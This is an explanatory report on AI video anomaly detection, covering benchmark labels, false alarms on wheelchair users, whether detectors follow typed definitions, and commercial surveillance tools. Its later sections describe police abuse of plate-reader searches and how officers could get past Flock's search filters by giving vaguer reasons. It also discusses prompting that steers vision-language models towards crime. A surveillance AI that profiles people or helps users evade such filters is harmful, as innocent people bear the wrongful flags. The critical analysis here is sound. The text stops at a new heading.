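A wheelchair user on a walkway raises the error of a model trained on people walking, much as the cyclist in Ped2 does. The wheels are unlike the training footage, and the person moves without the leg swing that the model predicts. In UCSD's clips this higher error counts as success, because the dataset's anomalies include wheelchairs, skaters and cyclists, according to Sultani and colleagues. *ADOC* gives a "person with a mobility scooter" as an example of a rare activity.

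More footage only partly solves the problem. Suppose one passer-by in 500 uses a wheelchair and the training footage shows 300 people. The chance that it shows no wheelchair user at all is

$$0.998^{300} \approx 0.55$$

With 1,500 people, the chance of filming no wheelchair users falls to about 5%, but the model would still see only about three. Training reduces the average error, and predicting those three badly barely raises it. If the dataset's creators have labelled wheelchairs as anomalies, more footage won't help, because they must keep wheelchairs out of the normal clips.

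Smaller differences can also cause false detections. *Spatio-temporal Video Parsing for Abnormality Detection* (2015) examined the 225 most confident ones that its method made on UCSD's other set of clips, Ped1. Some came from natural variation in how people walk, such as fast walking that the method misclassified as running. Someone with an unusual gait could well trigger the same error every day.

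Gao, Yang and Huang (2024), in *Scene-Adaptive SVAD Based On Multi-modal Action-based Feature Extraction*, tackle rare normal events directly. Their model first learns to connect video with the names of actions. It then describes each person in the ordinary footage by how strongly they match a long list of actions, and groups similar descriptions into clusters. The anomaly score of a new person is the distance to the nearest cluster:

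$$s = 1 - \max_m \, \text{sim}(r, c_m)$$

Here $r$ is the person's description, $c_m$ is the centre of cluster $m$, and sim measures how alike the two are. The formula doesn't include cluster size, so someone who does a rare thing can get a low score if a small cluster represents it. A user can also type that an event is normal, and the software lowers that event's score without retraining.

This improves on counting, but it needs either an example in the footage or a user who thinks of wheelchairs beforehand. The paper's tests use Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech, so the method gets credit for scoring cyclists as abnormal, and the results don't show how it treats wheelchair users. No published benchmark appears to measure false alarms on wheelchair users. Researchers could make one cheaply by filming people with wheelchairs, walking frames, white canes and prams going about their day, labelling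 every clip normal, and reporting the share that each detector flags.

### Why researchers fix the labels

The researchers have a good defence, which is that nobody can compare two detectors without an agreed answer sheet. Ramachandra and Jones measure a detector by the share of labelled events that it finds:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{anomalous tracks detected}}{\text{total anomalous tracks}}$$

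A track is one event followed from frame to frame. Both numbers and the count of false alarms depend on a fixed list of anomalies. If each team used its own idea of abnormal, a better score might only mean an easier list. The 2025 survey by Gao and colleagues could report that one-class methods had nearly stopped improving on Avenue and Ped2 only because the labels had stayed the same for years. The researchers are open about having chosen what counts as abnormal. Sultani and colleagues call anomalous behaviour "quite subjective" and acknowledge that views of it vary from person to person.

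A fixed list of anomalies can show which detector agrees with it more closely, but whether agreement is desirable depends on what the list contains. In Street Scene, a detector that found every other anomaly but ignored the loiterers, the workers in the bushes and the people on the bench would miss 46 of the 205 events, so its detection rate could not exceed 78%. A detector that also flagged everyone who stood still would score higher, even though loitering drew the attention of British camera operators and led them to little crime. The false alarm count would not correct this, because those flags count as correct.

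Benchmarks also overstate how often anomalies occur. In UCF-Crime's test set, 140 of the 290 videos contain one, a far higher rate than at a station, so a good score on it does not mean that most flags would be correct in use.

The field has meanwhile moved away from local norms. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) counted 46 papers on video anomaly detection at five major conferences in 2024 and 2025. All 46 described methods meant mainly for many scenes at once, and 16 relied on a language model's built-in notion of normality, which comes from web-scale training data. In their example of a boxing match, a fight in the ring is normal and a fight in the audience is not, but a model that has learned "fighting" as a category tends to flag both. They want researchers to return to one model per camera, which would help with the boxing match but would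 also bring back the problem with the bench.

Liu and colleagues propose instead to make the definition an input. They assume that the label $y$ depends only on the video $v$ and the anomaly definition $z$:

$$y = F(v, z)$$

On this view, datasets with conflicting labels use different values of $z$. A pedestrian on the road appears among PreVAD's normal videos but is an anomaly in TAD, a traffic dataset. Both labels can be right, because motorway operators need to know about people on foot. This is a sensible way to treat such conflicts, and it suits open-vocabulary monitors, whose users type $z$ themselves, provided the model follows what they type.

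The assumption also requires $z$ to be complete, which short labels rarely are. When Ramachandra and Jones annotated Street Scene, they had to decide when jaywalking begins, and chose the moment the person leaves the kerb. No training clip showed two people holding hands, so they also had to decide whether that was abnormal, and decided it was not. They made such decisions using what they called common sense. A shop manager who types "flag anyone loitering" leaves the same kind of decisions to the model.

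## Does the model follow the definition it is given?

When a shop manager types "flag anyone loitering", the software will look for loitering only if those words change its scores in the right direction. Designers have several ways to turn text into a score, and the text has far more influence in some than in others.

### From text to score

The simplest design uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on pairs of web images and captions. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into an embedding, and its training moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption. To score a video frame, the software compares the frame's embedding $v$ with the embeddings of two phrases, one describing a suspicious scene ($a$) and one describing a standard scene ($n$):

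$$s = \frac{e^{\cos(v,a)}}{e^{\cos(v,a)} + e^{\cos(v,n)}}$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A frame equally close to both phrases scores 0.5. Because the score measures resemblance to a phrase, the people who captioned pictures on the web largely determined what "suspicious" looks like.

In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection*, Zanella, Menapace and colleagues (2024) tried this on the crime videos of UCF-Crime and got an AUROC of 53.16%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing would get 50%. On XD-Violence they got 38.21%, which is worse than guessing. They think such models mostly learned to attend to foreground objects, while anomalies often depend on actions and background.

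The LAVAD method first turns the video into words. One model writes a caption for every sixteenth frame. Many captions are wrong, so the software replaces each one with whichever caption from the whole video best matches the frame. A language model, Llama 2, condenses ten captions from a ten-second window into a short summary, then rates the summary by choosing one of eleven values from 0 to 1. The software then averages the ratings of the summaries that best match each stretch of video. LAVAD reached 80.28% on UCF-Crime without any training on surveillance footage. Benschop and colleagues tested a similar design a year later.

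LAVAD's prompt asked Llama 2 to rate each scene as a law enforcement agency would, with 1 meaning "suspicious activities". The prompt listed no such activities, so their meaning had to come from Llama 2's training. For XD-Violence, the researchers dropped the police role and added "potentially criminal" because that wording scored better there.

Errors in the captions carry through to the rating. The supplement to *Harnessing Large Language Models for Training-free Video Anomaly Detection* gives the example of an empty road that captioning models described as a person riding a skateboard. In another case, a summary described a man as stealing a car when he was only behaving oddly near it, and LAVAD gave the scene a high score. Summaries can also include clothing, such as the hoodies worn by one group of men. The prompt does not tell the language model to disregard hoods, which British camera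 operators treated as a sign of trouble.

Liu and colleagues built a detector, LaGoVAD, around their idea of making the definition an input, and trained it on PreVAD. The user supplies a list of event names or short descriptions, and CLIP turns both the list and the video into embeddings. A fusion module adjusts each frame's embedding according to the text, and a final component converts the result into a score. That component also scores the embedding from before the fusion, which contains no information from the text. It blends the two scores with a weight $\lambda$ that training sets, roughly like this:

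$$s = \lambda \, s_{\text{with text}} + (1 - \lambda) \, s_{\text{video only}}$$

If training pushes $\lambda$ close to zero, the user can type anything and the scores will barely move.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that the text of the definition affects LaGoVAD's scores. In one example, the scores for someone knocking over a rubbish bin changed when the definition counted this as abnormal. When they stopped the text from influencing the frame scores, the average result across seven datasets fell from 76.4% to 73.8%. But the definition in those tests was each dataset's full list of anomalies, so the text could have helped by improving the model's detection of trouble in general. Liu and colleagues found that the scores became unstable when a definition contradicted itself, because the software has no way to get clarification from the user.

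### Following and blindness

Song and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*, proposed a cleaner way to ask whether the text matters. Take a video that contains a shooting and, later, an explosion. Definition following means that the highest scores move from the shooting to the explosion when the user changes the definition from one to the other. Definition blindness means that the scores stay the same. In the clearest case, the score $S$ for a video $V$ and a definition $z$ depends on the video alone:

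$$S(V, z) = a(V)$$

A detector that ignores the user's definition can still be good at finding dangerous events. It would flag both a shooting and an explosion, even if the user had typed only one of them.

The usual test hardly distinguishes a detector that follows the definition from one that flags anything unusual. In Drift@5, which Liu and colleagues designed, a tester selects some of a dataset's anomaly classes as the definition, counts all other frames as normal, and averages the results over five such selections. In one selection for XD-Violence, fighting, shooting and riots are abnormal, while abuse, car accidents and explosions count as normal. The detector should score a riot above an explosion. It should also score a riot above frames in which nothing happens, and there are so many of these that they dominate the result.

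AUROC compares pairs of frames, which lets Song and Lee split it exactly. Let $\omega$ be the share of truly uneventful frames among all the frames that should score low. Then:

$$\text{AUROC} = \omega \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{vs normal}} + (1 - \omega) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{vs other anomalies}}$$

Under Drift@5, $\omega$ is 0.964 on UCF-Crime, 0.879 on XD-Violence and 0.885 on MSAD. A similar protocol that tests one anomaly class at a time has shares between 0.786 and 0.930. For LaGoVAD on UCF-Crime, the sum is:

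$$0.964 \times 80.8 + 0.036 \times 49.9 \approx 79.7$$

When LaGoVAD was shown one frame of the kind of event the user asked for and one frame of a different crime, it gave the right frame the higher score 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. Its total of 79.7% still looks respectable because these comparisons barely affect the total, which would have been 81.5% if LaGoVAD had ranked every such pair correctly and 77.9% if it had ranked every pair wrongly.

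This can reverse a ranking. The table adds Song and Lee's own method, DeCoS, and an older detector, VadCLIP, which compares frames with text labels. All figures are AUROC percentages on UCF-Crime.

| Detector | Drift@5 | Against normal frames | Against other anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 79.7 | 80.8 | 49.9 |
| VadCLIP | 78.2 | 78.9 | 58.9 |
| DeCoS | 78.5 | 79.1 | 64.6 |

A buyer who chose a detector by the Drift@5 column would pick LaGoVAD, whose output depended least on which crime the buyer had named.

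Song and Lee also ran only the part of LaGoVAD that never receives the definition. It nearly matched the full model on Drift@5, a test meant to measure how well detectors adapt to changing definitions. It scored 84.7% on XD-Violence, against 85.9% for the full model, and 84.7% on MSAD, against 85.2%.

### Three stricter tests

Song and Lee's three replacement tests prevent uneventful frames from hiding a detector's failure to use the definition. DC-Disc leaves those frames out and measures how often the detector scores the named event above other kinds of anomaly, with 50% as chance. ΔDC-Det keeps them but scores the same footage with the right definition and with wrong ones, and reports how many AUROC points the right definition adds. ΔDC-Sel makes the same comparison within a single video that contains several kinds of event, and leaves out the uneventful frames. A detector that ignores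 the definition gets exactly zero on ΔDC-Det and ΔDC-Sel, however well it detects anomalies.

The table shows results on XD-Violence. LLaVA, InternVL3 and the two Qwen models are general open-weight vision-language models, and the other four are specialised detectors.

| Detector | Named event against other anomalies (DC-Disc, %) | Points added by the right definition (ΔDC-Det) | Points added, spliced clips (ΔDC-Sel) | Points added, natural videos (ΔDC-Sel) |
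|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 41.0 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| PLOVAD | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VadCLIP | 60.8 | 5.0 | 21.9 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 55.4 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 71.1 | 20.9 | 36.2 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4 | 19.2 | 34.2 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.5 | 17.7 | 27.1 | −6.1 |
| DeCoS | 87.1 | 49.2 | 53.5 | 36.1 |

PLOVAD's zeros are expected because its frame scores do not use the definition. LaGoVAD does take the definition as an input, but its results are almost the same. Its gain from the right definition stayed near zero on all three datasets even when Song and Lee replaced event names with plain descriptions, such as "a person firing a gun".

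The general models do much better on the first three measures, but the advantage then disappears. The spliced clips join pieces of two different videos. The natural ones are 43 XD-Violence videos in which at least two kinds of anomaly occur at separate times, such as a fight and then a shooting. On the natural videos, naming the right event did not improve the scores of InternVL3 and the Qwen models, and may have slightly lowered them.

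One likely reason is that a splice makes the task easy. The two pieces usually differ in place, lighting and camera, so a model can tell them apart without identifying what anyone is doing. In a natural video, the same people in the same street may be rioting at one moment and fighting at the next. If that is the explanation, models would probably also struggle with footage from a fixed camera, which always films one place. The sample is small, though, and even DeCoS's result varied by 8.6 points between training runs.

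DeCoS shows that a detector can be built to follow definitions much better. It measures how closely a frame matches the typed definition, then subtracts the frame's average match with a set of competing definitions, which removes what the definitions have in common. This works best with many competing definitions. When the user supplies only one definition, DeCoS can compare it only with "normal", and its DC-Disc result on XD-Violence falls from 87.1% to 79.7%.

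### What a typed answer loses

The table may slightly understate how well the general models perform, because Song and Lee asked each model to write a number between 0 and 1 and used that number as the score. Weeks later, Song and Lee (2026) showed in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* how much information this method discards.

Before a model answers "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each. Two clips with "yes" probabilities of 0.56 and 0.94 both produce the answer "yes", so the software treats them as equally alarming. The alternative is to average over the possible answers:

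$$s = \sum_a v(a) \, p(a)$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of answer $a$ (0 for "no", 1 for "yes") and $p(a)$ is its probability. Across four open models and seven answer scales, this raised the average AUROC on UCF-Crime from 76.95% to 84.61%. A finer scale did not solve the problem. When Song and Lee offered 91 possible answers, the models used about 13.

The loss is worst at the low false alarm rates a control room would want. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, typed answers caught 1.00% of the abnormal footage, and probabilities caught 16.46%. An operator who gets too many "yes" answers can't filter them with a stricter threshold, because they all have the same score. Even if the higher detection rate held for the 100,000 station passers-by with ten real incidents among them, the system would catch only one or two incidents and produce about 1,000 false flags.

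Tied scores also make published results less reliable. UCF-Crime's standard evaluation handles tied frames one at a time, so the result depends on their arbitrary order. For typed answers, the gap between the highest and lowest results that different orders could produce averaged 31 points.

Typed scores can't fully explain the failure on natural videos, since the same scoring gave large gains on the spliced clips. They probably explain part of it, because ties between scores pull any difference towards zero. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow definitions better. Song and Lee did not test commercial services, some of which may not return probabilities.

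### The same request in different words

If a model follows a definition, rewording the request without changing its meaning should make little difference. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The researchers cut test videos from ShanghaiTech and from CHAD, a higher-resolution dataset, into clips of one, two or three seconds, and asked the model to label each one 1 for anomalous or 0 for normal. A person wrote one prompt, and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini wrote twelve more of varying length for the same task. The researchers tried every prompt with and without the dataset's own list of anomalies.

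The table shows results for three of the prompts on three-second ShanghaiTech clips. Recall is the share of abnormal clips that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged clips that were abnormal.

| Prompt | Recall without the list | Recall with the list | Precision with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 5.1% | 35.7% | 88.9% |
| Medium length, by ChatGPT 5.2 Instant | 4.5% | 53.3% | 81.2% |
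| Long, by ChatGPT 5.2 Instant | 2.9% | 8.9% | 90.3% |

Naming the events in the prompt made the largest difference, which suggests that typed definitions can matter. But the medium prompt caught six times as many abnormal clips as the long one, though both asked for the same thing and included the same list of events. The long prompt was more carefully worded, so a manager who writes a more careful definition could end up with a system that misses more.

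Clip length had no consistent effect. With the medium prompt and the list, recall on ShanghaiTech rose from 36% for one-second clips to 53% for three-second clips. With the human prompt and the list, recall on CHAD fell from 13% to 7%. The labelling may explain part of this. A clip counts as abnormal if a single frame in it does, so longer clips labelled abnormal can contain more ordinary footage.

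Unlike the Gemini results, *MoG-VLM* reports that prompt wording made little difference. It tested four versions of its prompt on XD-Violence, including one stripped of its lists and rules, and AUROC varied by only 0.71 points. Two things could explain the difference. AUROC measures the order of the scores, which can hold steady while the number of "yes" answers changes a lot. XD-Violence also consists largely of shootings, riots and explosions, which need less explanation than cycling on a campus path.

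The 0.71 points could also mean that the model largely ignores its instructions, since changing their wording would then have little effect. A test that only separates anomalies from normal footage can't distinguish such a model from one that understands every version of the prompt.

Song and Lee argue that when scores change with the text, the named event's score must also rise relative to the others to show that the model is following the definition. Yao and colleagues' results don't show whether it did, because the list always named every anomaly in the dataset at once.

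### The lean towards "normal"

Without the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged almost no ShanghaiTech clips, but it was nearly always right when it did. With several prompts, its precision was 100% and its recall was below 3%. Yao and colleagues call this a conservative bias. Some of the bias may be reasonable disagreement with the dataset's labels, since ShanghaiTech counts cycling and running as abnormal and most people would not.

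Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar bias towards "normal" on UCF-Crime, where the anomalies are mostly crimes and the disagreement is harder to excuse. They attribute this "normality bias" to training data in which safe, everyday scenes far outnumber surveillance footage of crimes. Asking a model to reason step by step helped only a little, and they argue that long discussions of harmless details push the answer further towards "normal".

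To correct this, they add a bias in the other direction. A vision-language model, the "witness", answers questions about the video. A language model, the "detective", generates the questions, and a third role, the "supervisor", steers them both. These roles first examine the scene on one of four themes. The witness then answers a fixed set of questions written to steer its answers towards crime, and the supervisor gives the verdict. The researchers call this last stage "criminally-biased".

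The best version raised the F1 score for detecting anomalies on UCF-Crime, which combines precision and recall, from 40.28% to 52.08%. On a second set of clearer videos, the version whose theme was the people in the scene, including their demographics and clothing, had the highest detection score. Its lead over the other themes was under three points, so this is no evidence that demographics help. But that version puts a person's apparent age, sex or race into the record just before the questions about crime begin.

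Domingos and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, and that is the figure that matters most to harmless people. An invented example shows how much F1 can hide. Suppose a model detects 40% of crimes with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and a correction raises these to 52% and 0.5%. F1 on UCF-Crime's 140 abnormal and 150 normal test videos rises by 11 points, close to the gain that Domingos and colleagues reported. Here is what the same change does among the station's 100,000 passers-by:

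| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the benchmark | 57% | 68% |
| Real incidents flagged, out of 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 100 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 1% |

The extra false alarms barely show up in the benchmark because 0.5% of 150 normal videos is less than one video. In the station, detecting one more incident means flagging 400 more harmless people. The real correction could be better or worse than this, and it is impossible to tell which without the false alarm rate.

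The people most at risk of being wrongly flagged would be those whose behaviour has both an innocent and a sinister explanation, such as the man asleep on the bench, a friend waiting outside a shop or two men exchanging a piece of paper. A model that leans towards "normal" tends not to flag them, which in a station concourse is almost always correct. Questions written to look for crime make the model more likely to flag them. The case for the correction is that the same leaning can also make the model miss a man hitting his partner, and British operators showed how easily people watching a screen let that pass.

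A less drastic remedy may be to lower the threshold for a "yes", which an operator with access to the model's probabilities can do without telling the model to presume crime. Song and Lee found that, among the clips models answered "no" to, those with a higher probability of "yes" contained more anomalies, so a lower threshold would catch more of them. It would also produce more false alarms, but the operator can count these at each setting and decide where to stop. Whichever remedy an operator picks, the models' lean may not be equally strong for every neighbourhood, which researchers examined by testing language models on Ring videos.

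### Typing "loitering"

Nearly all of this evidence concerns violent crimes, accidents and explosions. Song and Lee say that their tests do not establish how detectors handle arbitrary definitions from users. The LaGoVAD team has since criticised its own Drift@5 as unnatural, because it can require a detector to treat an explosion as normal. In *ESOM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the definitions that vary from place to place concern minor rule-breaking, such as smoking or jaywalking, and they built a benchmark of 770 surveillance videos around that idea. Loitering belongs in the same group as smoking and jaywalking.

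A detector most needs the user's definition for minor categories such as loitering. Almost any model can detect an explosion without instructions, but standing still is abnormal only if someone defines it that way. PreVAD's anomaly categories don't include loitering, so LaGoVAD had no labelled examples of it in training. If LaGoVAD's scores depend mainly on the video rather than the definition, a manager who types "loitering" will get few flags for people standing about, but will get flags for fights, which the definition doesn't cover. The manager might take the lack of loitering flags as proof that nobody loiters.

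DeCoS could have the same problem despite its better results. It multiplies its score for how well the picture matches the definition by a general anomaly score, which comes from the part of LaGoVAD that never receives the text. If that part gives a person standing outside a shop a score close to zero, the final score will also be close to zero, however well the picture matches the definition.

A general vision-language model is more likely to react to the word itself. "Loitering" carries associations from the captions and news stories in which it appeared, many of them about crime. A manager who types only that word doesn't tell the model what counts, what doesn't, or when the event starts and ends. To reduce this kind of risk, *ESOM* replaces category names with neutral letters and supplies those details in writing.

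The clip may also lack the information needed to apply the definition. Loitering depends on how long someone stays, but Yao and colleagues' clips last up to three seconds and LAVAD's summaries cover ten. A woman who has waited one minute for a friend looks the same in such a clip as someone who has stood there for two hours. Unless the system also tracks how long each person has been present, the model has to judge from her clothes, her posture, the time of day and the kind of street.

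## Who writes the definitions in systems on sale?

A shop manager who types "loitering" into a commercial product writes only part of the definition. The vendor has already chosen the model, the ready-made alerts, which words are blocked, and how much the software records about each request. Vendors differ in how they divide this work with customers, and several changed the division during 2025 and 2026.

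### Ready-made alerts and typed ones

Ambient.ai, a Californian company that sells to corporate security teams, writes most of the definitions itself. It supplies a library of more than 150 "threat signatures", such as someone following an employee through a secure door, and the customer decides where to use them. The Chinese manufacturer Hikvision has long sold cameras with preset alerts for loitering and line crossing, and it added typed search to some of its recorders in 2025. Flock Safety, which sells number-plate readers and video cameras to American police forces, businesses and residents' associations, also offers presets. Its *Video Cameras* lists "Guardian Mode", people detection and visual alerts.

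Amazon's Ring lets subscribers search their own recordings with typed queries. In June 2025 its founder, Jamie Siminoff, announced work on alerts that would learn a household's routine and report departures from it. Under this one-class approach, nobody writes a definition of abnormal, because the system would infer it from the people who usually come to the door. Unless Ring excludes appearance from the anomaly score, a visitor who looks different from the usual ones will score as more anomalous than a neighbour doing the same thing.

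Flock's FreeForm leaves more of the wording to the user. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) introduced it as a way to find vehicles, such as a blue SUV with a racing stripe. The current product page, *Flock FreeForm*, also offers searches for people, such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat", and alerts when a match appears. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, WIRED reporters rebuilt part of the interface from code that loads in an officer's browser and found a watch list. The list monitors a marked part of a city until someone fitting a typed description, such as "person wearing scrubs", appears.

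A description of clothing is more objective than a request for "suspicious" people, but it also has a base-rate problem, which a better model cannot fix. Suppose one in every thousand passers-by is a man wearing a blue shirt and a cowboy hat, and 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day. Software that never makes a mistake will flag 100 men, all of whom match the definition the officer typed. At most one of them is the suspect, so at least 99 of the 100 are the wrong person.

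Verkada, another Californian camera company, offers similar searches and gives "person washing hands" as an example for hospitals. According to Verkada's product overview, a customer can turn a typed query into an alert with one click and use a slider to adjust how often it fires. The slider presumably moves the threshold. An official supervised that step in the French trial, but a Verkada customer can do it alone in a few seconds.

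Some presets define suspicion more directly. Flock's Multi-State Insights alerts police when "suspect vehicles" turn up in more than one state, which the company links to trafficking and organised theft. Lorry drivers and people who live near a state border also cross state lines. The ACLU argues that such tools use the camera network to generate suspicion as well as to investigate it. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, Flock is also testing OS Investigate, which would let police search for people and vehicles by their pattern of movement, without starting from a plate, a name or a crime.

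Less visible people also shape what these products recognise. Flock hired overseas workers through the freelance site Upwork to categorise footage of people and vehicles for training its models, as the technology news site 404 Media learned from material the company had accidentally exposed. Police officers can also rate FreeForm's results for relevance, and the software uses the ratings to refine what it shows. If officers tend to approve results that match their idea of a suspect, the software could learn that idea from their ratings.

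### Words that nobody may type

Flock's and Verkada's systems would probably both block Jay Stanley's example of a typed alert, "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". Flock blocks subjects including race, ethnicity and religion, according to TechRadar. Verkada prohibits terms for race, ethnicity or nationality, as well as "subjective descriptions", according to the company announcement in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search*.

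When Flock launched FreeForm, it said its moderation policy would keep searches to "objective criteria". But 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of typed searches for people, some of which named the target's race or signs of political affiliation. Either Flock added the race filter after those searches, or the filter missed them. The count may also include searches that police didn't make, because Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects Flock search records, attributes two of the quoted queries, "person on skateboard" and one about a construction hat, to a Flock employee.

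If a system bans subjective words, a manager who cannot type "suspicious man" has to describe what a suspicious man looks like, and may well settle on a raised hood. "Person in a hood standing by the door" contains no forbidden word. The new wording is an improvement because anyone who reads it can see what the manager meant and object to it, but the software will still flag the same people.

Ring faced this problem earlier, with posts that users wrote on its Neighbors app. In *Ring Neighbors & NPSS*, Friedman, Heydari and colleagues at New York University's Policing Project audited the company's dealings with police, using data up to 2021. They report that Ring removed post categories that made racial profiling easier, and barred certain posts about conduct that might have an innocent explanation. They doubted that moderation could go much further. A post may contain nothing prejudiced,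 they point out, even though prejudice is the reason its author thought the conduct worth reporting, and the same is true of a typed alert.

Flock has a second kind of filter, which checks the reason an officer gives for a search. According to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), if the reason concerns immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search skips every camera network that has the filter switched on. Flock switches it on automatically in states whose laws clearly prohibit such searches, and elsewhere an agency's administrator has to do it. An officer can presumably get past it by giving a vaguer reason. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American public-interest law firm that keeps a database of plate-reader abuse, found that officers rarely enter specific reasons.

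### What the search logs show

Officers who open Flock's software must accept that it records all queries for security and auditing. But Flock says its search filters do not process, store or log prohibited queries. If that is right, an agency can count the searches the filters allowed but not the ones they blocked. If an officer tried ten prohibited searches before finding one that worked, the log would contain only the last one.

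The records that do exist come in three versions, which Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs* sets out.

| Log | Covers | Officer's name | Typed search text | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | An agency's own searches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network | Other agencies' searches of its cameras | Redacted | Yes | Yes |
| Public | What the agency chooses to publish | Replaced by a code | Usually absent | Usually |

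A resident who wants to know what definitions the police have typed usually needs to file a public records request. Flock has advised agencies to consider redacting search reasons and plates before answering these requests. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the company also removed officer names, plates and filters from the logs it gives police agencies. Some police forces volunteer more. KERA News' *A look at Flock police cameras in Denton* (2026) reports that the public in Denton, Texas, can review the past 30 days of searches, though only administrators can run full audits.

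Ring went further with police requests for video. After the audit found that 15% of requests did not make clear which crime the police were investigating, Ring corrected the problem and published the full text of every request on the requesting agency's public profile. It closed the request tool in 2024.

Flock's logs mostly record plate searches, in which the officer picks an offence from a menu that Flock wrote. One choice is "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". In these searches the officer, not the software, has decided that someone was loitering, and uses the category to justify looking through the cameras. Records that Biddle obtained for *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People* (2026) show that police from several states searched the cameras of Plano, a small town in Illinois, under that heading more than 1,200 times. Most of the loitering searches had no case number. Officers in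 LaGrange, Georgia, searched more than 15,000 camera networks because someone had been "lingering at a stop sign around midnight last night".

A written policy can rule this out. The Corinth Police Department in Texas forbids using its plate readers for Class C misdemeanours, the state's lowest class of offence, and audits searches every six months. Its ban on targeting people by race or religion is looser because it covers only searches made "solely" on that basis.

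Other logs contain plainer abuse. Between June 2024 and October 2025, officers at more than 80 agencies entered terms such as "roma", or a slur for Roma people, in license plate searches, in many cases without mentioning any suspected crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found these entries and no sign that any of the thousands of agencies whose systems were searched had objected. *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses* describes a wider collection of more than 12 million searches by 3,900 agencies, including hundreds of searches concerning political demonstrations. A Texas sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*.

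The Institute for Justice lists well over 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse, many of which involve officers looking up partners or former partners. Logging searches did not reliably prevent the abuse. A sheriff's deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date, and police arrested him after newspaper reporters noticed odd patterns in the department's audit data. In another case, an officer saw a colleague looking up an ex-girlfriend's car and warned him he could get in trouble, according to an affidavit in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*.

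These cases are weak evidence of how common abuse is, because nobody knows how many searches went unexamined, but they do show that reading logs can uncover it. They involve misuse of a system that works as designed, whereas in Mountain View, California, the design itself was the problem. Police there discovered in early 2026 that Flock had silently enabled a statewide search setting on 29 of their 30 cameras, which allowed more than 250 agencies to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches, according to a report by the City of Berkeley (2026). The police chief shut the cameras down, and the city council ended the contract.

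In August 2026, Flock announced changes that let cities block outside searches tied to immigration (Fortune, 2026). The ACLU replied in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that this is not new and that Flock's earlier limits had repeatedly failed.

### What French shops count as a suspect gesture

Software for shops defines abnormal behaviour by customers' gestures rather than their clothes. Veesion, a Paris company, sells software that runs on a shop's existing cameras and sends staff a short clip when it detects a gesture associated with theft. According to the company, these gestures include putting goods in a pocket, bag or pushchair, or under clothing. Veesion says it does not use facial recognition.

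This definition is much better than "antisocial behaviour" because a person can check it against the clip. But the gesture isn't itself theft. A parent may use the hood of a pushchair as a basket, and many shoppers fill their own bags before they reach the till. They have stolen something only if they don't pay, and payment happens later, usually in front of another camera. So the software can identify every gesture correctly and still mostly flag customers who were going to pay.

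An alert's label can obscure who decides that behaviour is suspicious. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi* (Midy, 2026), a French parliamentary report on a bill to authorise such software in shops, describes an alert when the software detects a "mouvement suspect" (suspect movement). The shopkeeper must then analyse the sequence and act, but the movement has been labelled suspect before the shopkeeper looks. The label "item placed in pushchair" would describe the same clip and leave the shopkeeper to decide whether the action means anything.

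The parliamentary committee rewrote the bill as an experiment limited to preventing theft, with analysis in real time only. That restricts the purpose, but a company can still have a large say in which movements are flagged as possible theft.

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

The Baltimore County case shows how much can go wrong even when the target is as uncontroversial as a gun. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a student sat outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice, eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which the school system ran on its cameras, flagged him as possibly armed. He later told reporters that he had been holding the bag with both hands and one finger out.

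Staff in the school system's security department checked the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal had also received the alert and did not realise that they had cancelled it. She reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Several police cars arrived. Officers drew their guns, made the student kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no weapon.

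Omnilert acknowledged a false positive but said that the process had "functioned as intended", since the software had passed an image to people for quick verification. The superintendent made a similar defence, which is fair as far as the software goes. French law and most vendors also rely on a human decision after the flag, and here a human made the right one within minutes. But the alert had gone to more people than the cancellation reached, and the police responded to the original alert. They received it as a school's report of a person with a gun, and an officer could not tell from such a report that it began with a model misidentifying a crisp packet.

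### When identity is the target

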